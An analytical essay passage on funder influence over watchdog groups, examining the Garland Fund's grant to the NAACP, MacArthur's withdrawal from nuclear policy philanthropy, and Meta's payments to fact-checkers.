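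The board approved the plan six to five. A joint committee with three members from the Fund and two from the NAACP would oversee the money. But the Depression had shrunk the Fund's investments, and in October 1931 Baldwin told the NAACP that the Fund could not keep its promise. By Witt's count, it eventually paid barely $30,000.

### The letters of March 1930

The case for capture rests heavily on a few letters written while Ernst and White were cutting the first proposal to $100,000. On March 8 Ernst scolded White for being slow with cost estimates. White asked Johnson for advice, and Johnson guessed that Ernst wanted "the legalistic ones" among the plans included, "but you ought to make ours." White then told Ernst that the NAACP side found the request hazy, and added that if Ernst would explain it, "I will give you what you want." On March 28 White sent a draft "along the lines which you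 suggested" and claimed "no pride of authorship."

Francis interprets the delay as resistance and the final letter as a grudging surrender. Johnson's reply supports this to some extent, since he distinguishes Ernst's plans from "ours." White's offer to supply whatever Ernst wanted also resembles what the Lebanese awareness group did when it wrote a citizenship project for a donor who had lost interest in the environment.

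But the quoted passages are about costs, delay and vagueness, with no objection to schools or defense of the work on lynching. Ernst was also the NAACP's chief advocate on a divided board, and he may well have pressed the NAACP for better paperwork because he needed six of the board's eleven votes. In another memo, from January 1930, White listed *Moore* first among the NAACP's activities and did not mention education. Francis sees this as a sign of disapproval, but Johnson had asked what the NAACP was doing about Black labor, so White had little reason to mention schools.

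The best-documented loss, a smaller one, was money for *The Crisis*, the NAACP's magazine. White's draft had included it, but the version that went to the board left it out. The magazine's editor, W.E.B. Du Bois, complained that the directors had meant to exclude it from any benefit. Leaving it out was a real concession for a watchdog, because *The Crisis* was one of the main places where the NAACP published its reports on lynching.

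Francis also coded the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence was the leading subject in every year up to 1931, and education rose sharply afterward. The timing fits the grant well, but a board that has just received money for school lawsuits has to discuss them, whether or not it would have chosen them. The minutes are therefore good evidence of what the NAACP was doing but weaker evidence of what its leaders preferred. It is also hard to separate the Fund's influence from everything else that changed in the early 1930s, because there is no similar organization without a grant to compare the NAACP with.

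### Witt's answer

Witt traces the interest in schools to the NAACP's own leaders. Du Bois applied to the Fund in November 1924 for money to study school inequality in the South, and Johnson argued to it in December that better schools would help Black workers take their place in industry. The Fund gave Du Bois $5,000. Francis acknowledges the grant but treats schools as an afterthought in Johnson's 1924 memo, included to please a funder that liked education. Witt has the better evidence here. The Fund was still only answering proposals, so the idea for the study must have come from the applicant.

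The Fund also probably had little prior interest in public schools. Its education money went mostly to workers' colleges, such as Brookwood Labor College in New York. Its directors used the word "education" loosely, and in their records they called the 1922 anti-lynching advertisements an "educational campaign." A preference for education in that sense would not have pushed the NAACP away from its work against lynching.

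The Fund's directors also disagreed about what to support. *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (Witt, 2025) describes the 1930 vote on the NAACP grant as a fight between factions. Communist directors and their sympathizers, including Baldwin, opposed the grant and wanted to support groups calling for Black self-determination in the South. The liberals and social democrats beat them by one vote. If the Fund captured the NAACP, it did so over its founder's objections and with the help of the NAACP's leader.

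Johnson's double role makes it hard to say who conceded what. He and the NAACP had reasons to care about both causes. In draft chapters of the book, Witt (2020) tells how a white mob nearly killed Johnson in Jacksonville, Florida, in 1901. Johnson was then the principal of the city's leading Black school, which had just burned down, and had gone to a park to tell a reporter how the fire department let it happen. In June 1930, Johnson wrote the synopsis that recommended starting with unequal school funding. Francis attributes that decision to an internal process, but the footnote names Johnson as the document's author.

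Witt's explanation of why the NAACP wanted the school campaign has a weakness. A decade of failed strikes had convinced some directors that racial division was crippling the labor movement. Ernst and Johnson argued that equal schooling would help Black workers organize, and that winning in court would redirect large amounts of tax money to Black children. *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (Witt, 2025) therefore describes the lawsuits as part of a class strategy. But much of the evidence comes from people asking a labor-minded foundation for money, after its directors had complained that the NAACP had "no labor program." Applicants say what funders want to hear, whether about labor in 1930 or schools in 1924. In *Putting labor, civil rights, and civil liberties at the center*, Goluboff (2025) recalls once using the report that came out of the grant as evidence that the NAACP was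 relatively uninterested in Black labor.

### What the lawyers wanted

The NAACP's lawyers had more influence after the grant than before it. Arthur Spingarn, one of the NAACP's two representatives on the joint committee, was apparently as unsure as White about what Ernst wanted. The grant paid for Nathan Margold, the first lawyer to work full-time on the plan. In his 1931 report, Margold considered suing for equal funding but rejected the idea as hopeless, because each school district would need its own expensive trial and officials who lost could start cheating again the next year. If the courts banned compulsory segregation instead, districts would find it harder to spend money on white children alone.

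Charles Hamilton Houston, a former dean of Howard University's law school, became the NAACP's full-time counsel in 1934. Houston decided that $10,000 could not support national campaigns on both schools and transportation, and chose schools. The suits that followed challenged segregated higher education, unequal teacher salaries and unequal school facilities. The NAACP's own chief lawyer therefore made the final choice, but only between two issues that the Fund's committee had selected. White had protested in 1933 when the other issues were dropped.

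The change was probably neither simply forced nor freely chosen. Lynching was dropped during a negotiation between the Fund, which had the money, and the NAACP, which had a seat on the Fund's board. The later cuts happened because the Fund was running out of money, which would have required hard choices under any funder. Francis is most persuasive about the policy change of May 1929, because once the Fund's committees were designing projects, the NAACP could no longer propose its own first choice and wait for an answer. But Francis quotes no letter in which anyone at the Fund asks the NAACP to give up its work on lynching, and the NAACP kept pressing Congress for an anti-lynching law, though on a smaller scale than before.

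Witt once argued that the NAACP had co-opted the Fund, but now prefers the term "mutual remaking." Bhargava (2026), the president of a present-day foundation, concludes in the review *A Lightning Strike of a Lineage* that each side captured the other to some extent. That seems right as a description of the relationship, but it doesn't establish what the NAACP would have done with $100,000 and no committee.

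### Control or channeling

Sociologists had been arguing about foundations and the civil rights movement long before this exchange. Some held that patrons control movements. Robert Allen, for example, argued in 1969 that the Ford Foundation had used grants to tame the Congress of Racial Equality, moving it from Black power to Black capitalism. Others held that patrons channel movements by giving money to groups that have offices, accountants and lawyers, which gradually makes the movement as a whole more professional and usually more moderate.

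Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested these ideas in a 1986 paper, *Channeling Black Insurgency*, which combined newspaper reports of protests with data on funding. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, they asked whether professional organizations and outside money had started the movement, and whether elite funding had then co-opted or channeled it. They found that outside money followed protest, and they favored the view that elite funding had channeled the movement rather than co-opted it.

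The order of events shows that foundations did not create the movement, but they could still have controlled parts of it later. The distribution of the money is more informative. The slides chart the funding of seven civil rights organizations from 1952 to 1970. The scale has to reach $16 million a year to include the National Urban League, but only $3.5 million for the other six. According to the slides, militancy by radicals increased funding for moderates. That would be a selection effect, in which donors frightened by one group gave to another.

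The Garland Fund fits half of this pattern. Its first grant also came after the movement had mobilized, when the NAACP's anti-lynching campaign was six years old. But its directors were mostly further left than the NAACP, and they disliked the Urban League's ties to business. Garland himself thought the NAACP grants weren't radical enough. The Fund nevertheless became best known for paying lawyers. Lawsuits are easy to put in a grant proposal because they have budgets, defendants and a result to report to a board, and this may favor them whatever the funder's politics. Witt calculates, though, that the legal campaign used only 3 percent of the Fund's resources, and that three quarters of the nearly $100,000 the Fund gave to Black organizations went to other things. These included the defense of Ossian Sweet and his family, whom Detroit prosecutors charged with homicide after they defended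 their home against a white mob.

### The problem of *Brown*

The redirected campaign produced one of the most celebrated legal victories in American history, and Francis believes it would never have happened without the Fund's money. That success does not by itself show that the Fund's judgment was better than the NAACP's, or that there was no drift.

Whether the NAACP drifted depends on why it changed, not on how well the change turned out. If Johnson and White came to think that schools were the best target available, the NAACP changed its strategy rather than drifted, and that would be true even if it had lost every case. If they would have preferred to build on *Moore* but gave way because the money was for something else, it drifted, despite the victory in 1954. The NAACP kept bringing school cases for two decades after the Fund's money ran out, which suggests commitment, but by then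 it had lawyers, precedents and a reputation in that field, so its persistence doesn't settle the question.

*Brown* also did serious harm. Witt, who defends the campaign, cites estimates that desegregation displaced nearly 40,000 Black teachers and 2,250 Black principals in the 25 years after the ruling. In 1935, after leaving the NAACP, Du Bois wrote that Black children needed neither segregated nor mixed schools but "an education."

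Nobody can say what a well-funded campaign against racial violence would have achieved instead. In the 1920s the NAACP had some reason for optimism. It had won a Supreme Court case, the House had passed an anti-lynching bill, and its leaders believed that advertisements paid for by the Fund had sharply reduced lynchings. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022. The campaign may never have had a chance in the Senate, or it may have needed the lawyers and money that went to the schools.

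## Nuclear policy institutes and the MacArthur Foundation

When the Garland Fund ran short of money, the NAACP could turn to its members for support. Institutes that study nuclear weapons policy rely much more on foundations, and in 2021 they learned that one of their two largest supporters, the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, would stop funding the field. Many of these institutes are at least partly watchdogs. They examine what governments do with nuclear weapons and try to stop some of it. The Arms Control Association and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for example, pressed Congress to cut or cancel a new intercontinental missile. Many of the institutes also train experts and host unofficial talks between rival governments.

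### A field with two large donors

MacArthur became dominant partly because other donors left. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) reports that 75 foundations were making grants in international security in 1984, when MacArthur set up its peace and security program. By 1994 the number had fallen to 25, and more foundations, including Ford, withdrew in the 2000s. By 2020 MacArthur and Carnegie Corporation of New York were the only large foundations still funding nuclear work.

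Estimates of MacArthur's share vary. Matthew Bunn, who directed Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom, told Politico that it was 40 to 55 percent of nongovernmental funding for nuclear policy worldwide (Bender 2021, *‘A big blow’*). *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) used a database of grants to estimate it at about $15 million of $47 million a year, or roughly a third. Part of the difference may come from which years and grants each estimate includes. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* put MacArthur's spending at around $20 million a year, which would be 43 percent of Toma's total.

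The figures for individual organizations are clearer. Most of those below come from Bender's article, and the Center's come from its director's letter to supporters, also titled *‘A big blow’* (Tierney, 2021).

| Organization | MacArthur grant | Annual budget | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project on Managing the Atom | – | – | More than half |
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | $335,000 a year | About $1.2 million | 28% |
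| Arms Control Association | $400,000 for one year | $1.6 million | 25% |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | $700,000, perhaps over several years | $2.8 million | Up to 25% |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | – | – | "Small" |

Carnegie was the only other large foundation to which all of these organizations could turn.

### The decision to leave

MacArthur narrowed its nuclear program before ending it. In 2015 it made nuclear work one of its "big bets," large, time-limited programs with ambitious goals. It wanted countries to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used in bombs, and to eliminate their stocks under an agreement negotiated by 2030. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, the foundation put more money into defending existing treaties and norms. It also stopped funding work on security between India and Pakistan. This narrowed the field without anyone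 suppressing a finding, because researchers who wanted to keep studying that rivalry had to find another donor.

In 2017 MacArthur hired a consulting firm, ORS Impact, to evaluate the program. Between October 2014 and June 2020, the program made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organizations. In *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) examined whether there was a "line of sight" from the work so far to the goal. They found that grantees had done much of what the strategy called for in the short term, including contributing to the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and keeping unofficial channels between governments open. But the United States had pulled out of several agreements, and the treaty system was considerably weaker than in 2015. The evaluators saw no clear path to the larger goals unless political conditions improved and the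 foundation revised its strategy.

That finding supports changing the goal at least as well as it supports leaving. The MacArthur Foundation itself warned that the evaluation did not assess the wider field or grantees' efforts in general, and that using it that way would be a misuse. Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, found it puzzling that the board had not moved the money to nuclear work with better prospects. John Palfrey, who became MacArthur's president in 2019, later gave Inside Philanthropy a broader reason for leaving. He said in *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* that a foundation has to end programs to change with the times and support a more diverse set of grantees.

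MacArthur has also pointed out that its big bets were always temporary, but its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) acknowledges in a footnote that the nuclear program ended earlier than planned. So the grantees lost their funding because of a goal they hadn't chosen, a political climate they couldn't control and the foundation's wish to do something new. None of this suggests that MacArthur was punishing anyone for criticism, and good work would probably not have saved the program.

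### The last $30 million

MacArthur decided to leave at the end of 2020 and told grantees in 2021. It also promised about $30 million in final grants, which it called a capstone. It made the last grant decisions in June 2022 and planned to leave the field at the end of 2023. Nearly $26 million went to four purposes:

| Purpose | Amount | Grantees |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible support for established institutions | $12.8 million | 10 |
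| Bringing new people and organizations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 |
| Challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 |
| Safety and security of nuclear power as a climate solution | $3.1 million | 5 |

This was a considerate exit by the standards of philanthropy, and several grantees said so. The foundation gave three years' notice, far more than USAID's grantees got in 2025. Still, half of this money went to themes the foundation had chosen, when its grantees most needed to pay for whatever they would do after it left.

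The 2024 evaluation drew on interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. Nearly half of the ten established institutions had found some replacement money, but most of the ten worried that they could not continue as before. Women and people of color who had recently entered the field were among the people MacArthur had just spent $5.5 million to bring in. A few grantees reported that they were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

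Toma had predicted with "very high confidence" that the withdrawal would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain." The evidence so far is much weaker than that and consists mostly of remarks by people with reasons to slant what they say. In 2021, after the Center lost its largest grant, Tierney urgently asked supporters to "dig deeper." In 2024 Tierney told Inside Philanthropy that the Center was "very stable," while Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin, called the exit "disruptive." A director looking for donors has reason to show that the organization needs money without suggesting that it will fail. The evaluation has a similar weakness because MacArthur commissioned it, and some grantees were unlikely to criticize the foundation harshly while they still hoped it would return. Tierney mentioned "keeping our channels open" because of that hope.

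Toma expected a funding gap of only about $5 million a year, because a new donor, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give around $10 million annually. But in April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York, by then the largest private funder of nuclear work, acknowledged that support had "dwindled." Its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) describes a group of funders, including Longview, that would give up to $10.2 million over about two years, which is less than MacArthur alone had been giving in a single year.

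The group funded 12 of the nearly 500 applications to its first call for proposals, for a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page puts the value of the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the grants covered about 8 percent of that sum. The call was open worldwide, and many applicants may never have had money from MacArthur, so the shortfall doesn't measure the effect of MacArthur's exit, but it does show how little an institute could count on from the remaining foundations.

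### Money from governments and arms makers

An institute that can't get foundation money may turn to governments, as many did after earlier foundations left, or to the companies that build nuclear weapons. Both have a stake in what it publishes. The Arms Control Association takes no money from the US government, and the Bulletin takes none from governments or companies involved in nuclear weapons, but most institutes don't refuse such money.

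The main study of this funding is Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), *No such thing as a free donation?* They started with the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defense think tanks in a 2017 index, which came to 53 because the lists overlapped. They dropped seven that didn't publish enough about their donors and one that worked only on corruption and financial transparency. They then searched the donor lists of the other 45 for companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons systems and for 39 governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence.

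They reported that all 45 had at least one such donor. Governments had given to 91 percent, companies to 58 percent, and both to 56 percent. These percentages imply that 42 think tanks had such a donor, not 45, and the difference may come from institutes that are themselves part of a government. The definition of a donor is broad and covers every member of NATO, so a small grant from Norway's foreign ministry counts, as does the $1.6 million to $3.6 million that the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington received from 11 weapons companies in one year. Because nearly every think tank had such funding, there was no group without it whose publications could serve as a comparison.

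Donor lists can't show whether money influenced anyone's work, as Responsible Statecraft had conceded about its own count of industry donations in 2021. Egeland and Pelopidas therefore also interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for donors. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. One, asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, answered "all the time." Another had been told early on not to work on their area of expertise because a big funder considered it controversial. A third described a think tank that closed after its largest donor, a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, suddenly canceled its funding. The analyst was sure the donor did this because the think tank had criticized deterrence.

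The grant managers' accounts are harder to dismiss than the analysts'. Analysts might blame donors for their own caution, but donors have little reason to invent a wish to influence the people they fund. Two donors were counting on recipients to adjust their work in advance. A manager at a weapons contractor hoped that grants would make recipients think twice before contradicting the company's interests, and a former foreign ministry official called the possibility of withholding future grants "the main deterrent we have."

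Interviews can reveal that an analyst softened a sentence or never wrote a proposal, which a budget wouldn't show. But 13 interviews can't show how common such self-censorship is. Egeland and Pelopidas chose some interviewees deliberately and found others through earlier ones, and analysts who left in frustration may have been more willing to talk. The interviewees were anonymous, so outsiders can't check their stories. Egeland and Pelopidas acknowledge these limits and say their results make the influence of funding plausible but don't prove it. They also left out donors who favor disarmament, so the study offers little evidence about whether MacArthur's grantees censored themselves to please it.

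Think tanks usually reply that they disclose their donors and have rules protecting researchers' academic freedom. Disclosure helps, and Egeland and Pelopidas could not have done their study without it. But few of the think tanks published the full amounts and sources of their grants, and journalists who quote a think tank seldom mention who funds it. Academic freedom rules can protect an analyst whose finished report annoys a donor, but they are much less useful to one who can't get a grant to start the work. One interviewee felt somewhat protected because the main funder could not easily withdraw its money, and that may protect researchers better than a written promise of independence.

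Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that donors have the most influence through a selection effect, since analysts who support deterrence are more likely to get funding and jobs. One interviewee said there was no funding at all "for questioning nuclear deterrence."

### Who pays to question deterrence

MacArthur was about to provide that funding. Its $4.3 million for challenging deterrence theory went to recipients that included Managing the Atom and Chatham House, a London institute that was also in Egeland and Pelopidas's sample. Then the program ended while the grantees were still working on the research. Although MacArthur had narrowed the range of questions the field studied when it dropped India and Pakistan, its grants for challenging deterrence widened that range. Its exit therefore removed funding for some of the questions it had recently begun to support, as well as for salaries.

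The new funders have different priorities. Longview's first is "future-proofing nuclear deterrence," by which it means studying how AI, weapons in space and missile defense affect stability. Three of the 12 projects that the funders' group chose in January 2026 deal with weapons or conflict in space, a theme Carnegie had named when it launched the group. The second call, which closed in May 2026, was for work on escalation and crises, verification, and governance and expert talent, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*.

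These are serious subjects, and weapons in orbit might have attracted researchers without any grants. A skeptic about deterrence could probably also write a proposal that fits, much as the Lebanese forest group turned welfare money into environmental work. Institutes have some protection too, because each funder in the group decides for itself which proposals to support, and one funder's refusal doesn't bind the others. But the same call for proposals sets the themes for all the funders, so an institute that wants to ask whether deterrence works at all now has to present its question as something else or look for other funding.

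## Fact-checkers paid by Meta

MacArthur gave nuclear institutes grants lasting a year or more and mostly let them decide what to write. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid fact-checkers by the article, and only for articles about certain kinds of posts on its own platforms. The fact-checking movement took shape in the United States in the mid-2000s as a watchdog on politicians, with sites such as FactCheck.org and PolitiFact. By 2020, most of the world's fact-checks concerned rumors and misleading pictures on social media, and Meta was becoming the main source of income for many fact-checking organizations.

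The arrangement only partly resembled a company paying its own auditor. Meta paid the fact-checkers, but they checked its users' posts rather than its own conduct, so an unfavorable verdict did the company little harm. The bigger danger was that fact-checkers would neglect whatever Meta didn't pay for.

### How the program worked

Meta, then called Facebook, started the program in December 2016. Donald Trump had won the presidential election a month earlier, and some people thought false stories on the site had helped him. To join, an organization had to sign the code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which is based at the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit. Outside assessors check each signatory every year for nonpartisanship and for openness about its funding and methods. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) reported 25 partners in 14 countries. By early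 2025, nearly 160 projects were participating, about a third of the world's active fact-checkers, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025).

Software and user complaints put suspicious posts into a queue. Fact-checkers chose which to review, and Facebook's *Responding to The Guardian* (2018) pointed out that they could also rate stories from outside the queue. They researched each claim, wrote an article about it and gave the post a rating such as "false," "partly false" or "missing context." Facebook then moved posts rated "false" lower in people's feeds, which by its own figures cut their future views by more than 80 percent on average.

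Facebook did not pay its first fact-checking partners until 2017, according to Nieman Lab's *Facebook is paying its fact-checking partners now* (2017). The contracts were confidential, but several partners described them anonymously for the BBC's *Matter of fact-checkers* in 2019. Facebook paid a fixed fee per article, about $800 in the United States and around a quarter of that in poorer countries. At the start of 2019 it also set a monthly limit, typically 40 articles per organization. At that limit, an American partner could earn about $32,000 a month and one in a poorer country about $8,000. Facebook said that partners rarely exceeded the limit, but one editor told the BBC that staff stopped submitting reviews as they neared it and held the work until the next month.

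A flat fee favors quick work. A reverse image search may be enough to show that a photograph is old, while testing a minister's claim about unemployment can take days. The second kind of check often earned nothing, because Facebook excluded politicians' own statements from the program.

### The exemption for politicians

In *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech*, Clegg (2019) defended this exemption on the company's behalf. He argued that where democracy is well established and the press is free, what politicians say is "already arguably the most scrutinized speech there is." But fact-checkers provided some of that scrutiny, and the company was now paying them to scrutinize something else. The company also argued, in a policy that Poynter (2022) quoted, that limiting political speech would leave people less informed about what their elected officials were saying.

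The rule covered candidates as well as officeholders. Snopes (2022) reported on a memo in which Meta told its partners that Trump would count as a politician again once he announced a new run for president. Partners could still publish fact-checks of politicians on their own websites, but they couldn't attach a rating to the original post.

A British case shows how the rule worked in practice. During the 2019 election campaign, the Conservative Party edited a video to make it look as if Keir Starmer, a senior Labour politician, couldn't answer a question about Brexit. The charity Full Fact knew it couldn't rate the party's own post, so it rated copies that other people had shared. Facebook told it to remove those ratings too. Tobitt (2020) reports in *Facebook told Full Fact to remove fact-check ratings on doctored video* that Full Fact complied. It left its article about the video online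 but deleted the text giving the Facebook rating.

Full Fact had received £312,507 from the program between July 2019 and November 2020, and it still disclosed the episode in a public report that criticized Facebook's policy. So the money doesn't seem to have made it timid about its funder. But Facebook controlled whether people who saw the video on its site would also see a warning.

### How much of the income came from Meta

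The IFCN surveys its signatories every year. The latest edition, the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), covers 141 organizations in 71 countries and compares 2025 with the year before:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in Meta's program | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| Average reported share of revenue from Meta | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
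| Checked mostly political claims | 11% | 19% |
| Checked mostly nonpolitical online falsehoods | 31.4% | 24.1% |

The 2025 averages for all revenue sources add up to 128 percent, perhaps because each average excludes organizations that left that source blank. The 34.3 percent in the second row therefore can't be Meta's share of the whole field's income.

Of the 85 organizations that answered a separate question about Meta's share of their revenue, 32 (37.7 percent) said that Meta supplied more than half of their 2025 revenue, and 21.2 percent said that it supplied more than three quarters. An organization that gets more than three quarters of its revenue from Meta has a Herfindahl index of at least 0.56, the equivalent of fewer than two equal funders. The 32 organizations were nearly a quarter of everyone surveyed, and losing Meta would probably have forced them to shrink drastically or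 close. Others could have managed without Meta's money. Full Fact lists £342,712 from Meta in 2025 out of a total income of £3,054,478, or 11 percent, which was less than it raised from individual donors.

### From politicians to viral posts

The best figures on what fact-checkers worked on come from a master's thesis by Thomas Van Damme at the University of Antwerp, which 何 summarizes in *【查核運動全球趨勢】亞洲成全球事實查核運動主戰場*, a report for the Taiwan FactCheck Center. Van Damme analyzed five years of output, 110,159 fact-checks by 134 organizations, using ClaimReview, a standard set of tags that many fact-checkers add to their articles to help search engines find them. Politicians' statements were the subject of more than half of the checks in 2016 and less than a tenth in 2020, while social media posts rose to about two thirds. Nearly half of the 2016 checks found the claim true, but by 2020 most found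 it false or partly false, probably because fact-checkers were choosing claims that were obviously wrong.

The number of checks on politicians may have risen even though their share fell, because fact-checkers published about 5,000 checks a month in 2020, more than in the whole of 2016. For example, if the 2016 total was 4,000 and 55 percent concerned politicians, that would be 2,200 checks. Eight percent of the roughly 60,000 checks in 2020 would be 4,800. Some of the growth in total checks, however, may only reflect more organizations using the tags.

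Graves, Bélair-Gagnon and Larsen (2023), in *From Public Reason to Public Health*, asked fact-checkers how they understood this change, which people in the field call the debunking turn. They interviewed 39 fact-checkers around the world between October 2020 and July 2021 and analyzed 14 sessions from the field's annual conferences. One of Meta's North American partners thought their organization would have done more work on online misinformation anyway, but added, "I don't think we'd be doing nearly as much as we're doing." Another partner criticized outlets that picked the easiest items they could bill Facebook for. A former political fact-checker who had never joined the program worried that claims reaching millions of people went unchecked while colleagues earned fees for "silly claims about a horse dewormer."

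Other partners said the fees paid for more political work. Graves later agreed in an interview with Poynter (2023), calling it "unquestionable" that platform revenue had helped support checks on public figures, among other things. But Graves also said some outlets had given up political fact-checking and others had made it secondary. In a quick count that Graves called unscientific, only about 21 of PolitiFact's latest 100 checks concerned public figures.

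The interviews also suggest that fact-checkers changed their view of what their work was for. Watchdogs usually have influence because the public reads their findings. One fact-checker, whose outlet relied mainly on platform contracts, said "the goal is for people not to read the story," since success meant that the false post never spread. Graves and colleagues describe this as a move from informing citizens to protecting them, as a public health agency might. The new goal isn't necessarily worse, and several interviewees found it rewarding that a rating would immediately reduce a rumor's audience. But it can be met only if the platform acts on the rating, so a fact-checker who adopts it depends on the platform for access as well as funding.

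Interviews can't measure how much work moved from one subject to another. Vinhas and Bastos (2025), in *Meta's 3PFC Speech Governance*, are trying to do this by separating the checks that partners made for Meta from those they made independently. Their sample has 2,210 articles from 2019 to 2021 by partners in Argentina, the Philippines, Portugal, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They classified 1,424 of them, or 64 percent, as work for the program. The balance varied a lot:

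| Organization | For Meta | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Africa Check (South Africa) | 416 | 90 |
| Polígrafo (Portugal) | 206 | 150 |
| Full Fact (United Kingdom) | 179 | 160 |
| Chequeado (Argentina) | 177 | 212 |
| AFP (units in three countries) | 127 | 5 |

Vinhas and Bastos's preliminary results show that the great majority of the checks for Meta dealt with viral posts by anonymous users. This is less informative than it seems, because they had Facebook data identifying 778 of the program's checks and used the typical features of those to classify the rest. If Full Fact wrote about a viral post on its own initiative, they could easily have counted that article as a check for Meta.

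Vinhas and Bastos's earlier study, *The WEIRD Governance of Fact-Checking and the Politics of Content Moderation* (2023), drew on interviews with 37 fact-checking experts in 27 countries outside the rich West. The interviewees said that they increasingly prioritized viral content and that the program kept them from holding local politicians to account. This matters more in a country with one or two fact-checkers than in the United States, where if one outlet doesn't check a politician, another probably will.

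### Did misinformation change instead?

Fact-checkers may have turned to viral posts because the posts had become more dangerous, and a change made for that reason is not mission drift. The founder of an Asian outlet linked rumors forwarded on WhatsApp to more than 31 lynching deaths in India. Others told Graves and colleagues that the old distinction was breaking down because politicians had started repeating rumors from the internet.

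The pandemic is the most obvious candidate for such a change. *How COVID drove the evolution of fact-checking* (Siwakoti, Yadav and colleagues, 2021) counted the tweets in which 15 fact-checking organizations linked to their own work in 2019 and 2020. Most of them added COVID checks to their usual work, but at five, including Africa Check and Chequeado, other checks fell as COVID checks rose. Tweets are an imperfect record of what an organization publishes, and the study didn't separate politicians' claims from anonymous ones. Still, it suggests that the pandemic increased the total amount of fact-checking more than it displaced other subjects.

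The pandemic also came too late to have started the turn to debunking, which Graves dates to 2017 and 2018. The alarm about "fake news" after the 2016 election is a better explanation. But that alarm also led Facebook to create the program, so the money and the new concern arrived at almost the same time, and their effects are hard to separate.

Van Damme found that checks of social media content rose similarly among partners and organizations outside Meta's program, a result that Graves and colleagues report only in a footnote. If non-partners changed about as much as partners, Meta's fees can't be the whole explanation. But 78 percent of the organizations in the data worked with Facebook, which leaves only about 30 for comparison. Some of those may have been copying the partners or hoping to join the program.

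Part of the turn to debunking happened without any organization changing its mission. The news agency AFP launched its fact-checking service in 2017 to verify digital content, and the service became the largest fact-checker in the world. Many other new outlets have only ever debunked rumors. By paying for this work, Meta helped such organizations grow faster than those that checked politicians, which is the selection effect on a very large scale. Meta's money probably made the turn to debunking much larger but did not start it. The evidence for drift is strongest for the older political fact-checkers that cut back on their original work, but nobody has published a count of them.

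### After January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end the program in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, accused fact-checkers of bias, an accusation that Full Fact's chief executive "absolutely" rejected (Maher, 2025). Meta said in *How fact-checking works* that the change would come "in the coming months," whereas MacArthur had given its grantees three years. The replacement, Community Notes, lets users add context to posts that may be misleading. Meta (2026) stresses that contributors write and rate the notes themselves.

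Zuckerberg also associated fact-checkers with censorship, although Meta decided what happened to a post after they had rated it. *From moderation to chaos* (Cazzamatta, 2026) followed up 2,053 checks by 16 partners in eight European and Latin American countries and found that the false content had disappeared in only about 30 percent of cases. Most of the rest stayed up, with or without a label. The partners still took much of the blame for Meta's moderation, much as OCCRP's critics used its American grants against it.

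In the IFCN's survey for 2025, 45.3 percent of organizations reported falling revenue. Two thirds described themselves as financially vulnerable, and another 8.8 percent were in crisis, with problems such as struggling to meet payroll or being at risk of closing within six months. Meta's decision can't account for all of this, because the program had formally ended only in the United States. Only 18.2 percent said they had lost an agreement with any technology platform, but more than twice as many had cut staff. The end of USAID funding also hurt fact-checkers that year, particularly in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America.

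Fewer organizations closed than one might expect from these numbers. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) found continuing losses, and the fact-checking section of The Dispatch, an American news site, had become nearly dormant, but the vast majority of projects were still working. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, described a similar mix of difficulty and resilience at the field's conference that June.

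Some of the replacement income creates new conflicts of interest. According to VERA Files' *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*, the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, which had depended mainly on Meta, turned to government bodies and private companies for funding. It worked with the police on misinformation about scams. Its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, said it had protected its editorial independence, but a fact-checker may find it harder to question a police statement after working with the police.

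The IFCN also gave $30,000 each to 25 of 51 eligible applicants, according to Poynter's *IFCN awards $750,000 to 25 fact-checkers navigating a funding crisis*. At the rates the BBC reported in 2019, that would replace less than one month of the maximum fees for an American partner, or almost four months for a partner in a poorer country. More than half of the organizations surveyed received some support from the IFCN in 2025. The IFCN also certifies fact-checkers, so many now rely on it for both money and accreditation.

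The survey for 2025 also gives a first hint of how fact-checkers respond when Meta's share of their income falls. The proportion that checked mostly political claims rose from 11 to 19 percent, which would make sense if the fees had been drawing them toward viral posts. But the proportion that covered elections and political claims at all fell from 95.6 to 87.6 percent, which fits the partners' argument that the fees had been subsidizing that work. Each change is small, about 11 organizations, and 2024 had unusually many national elections, which may have affected the comparison.

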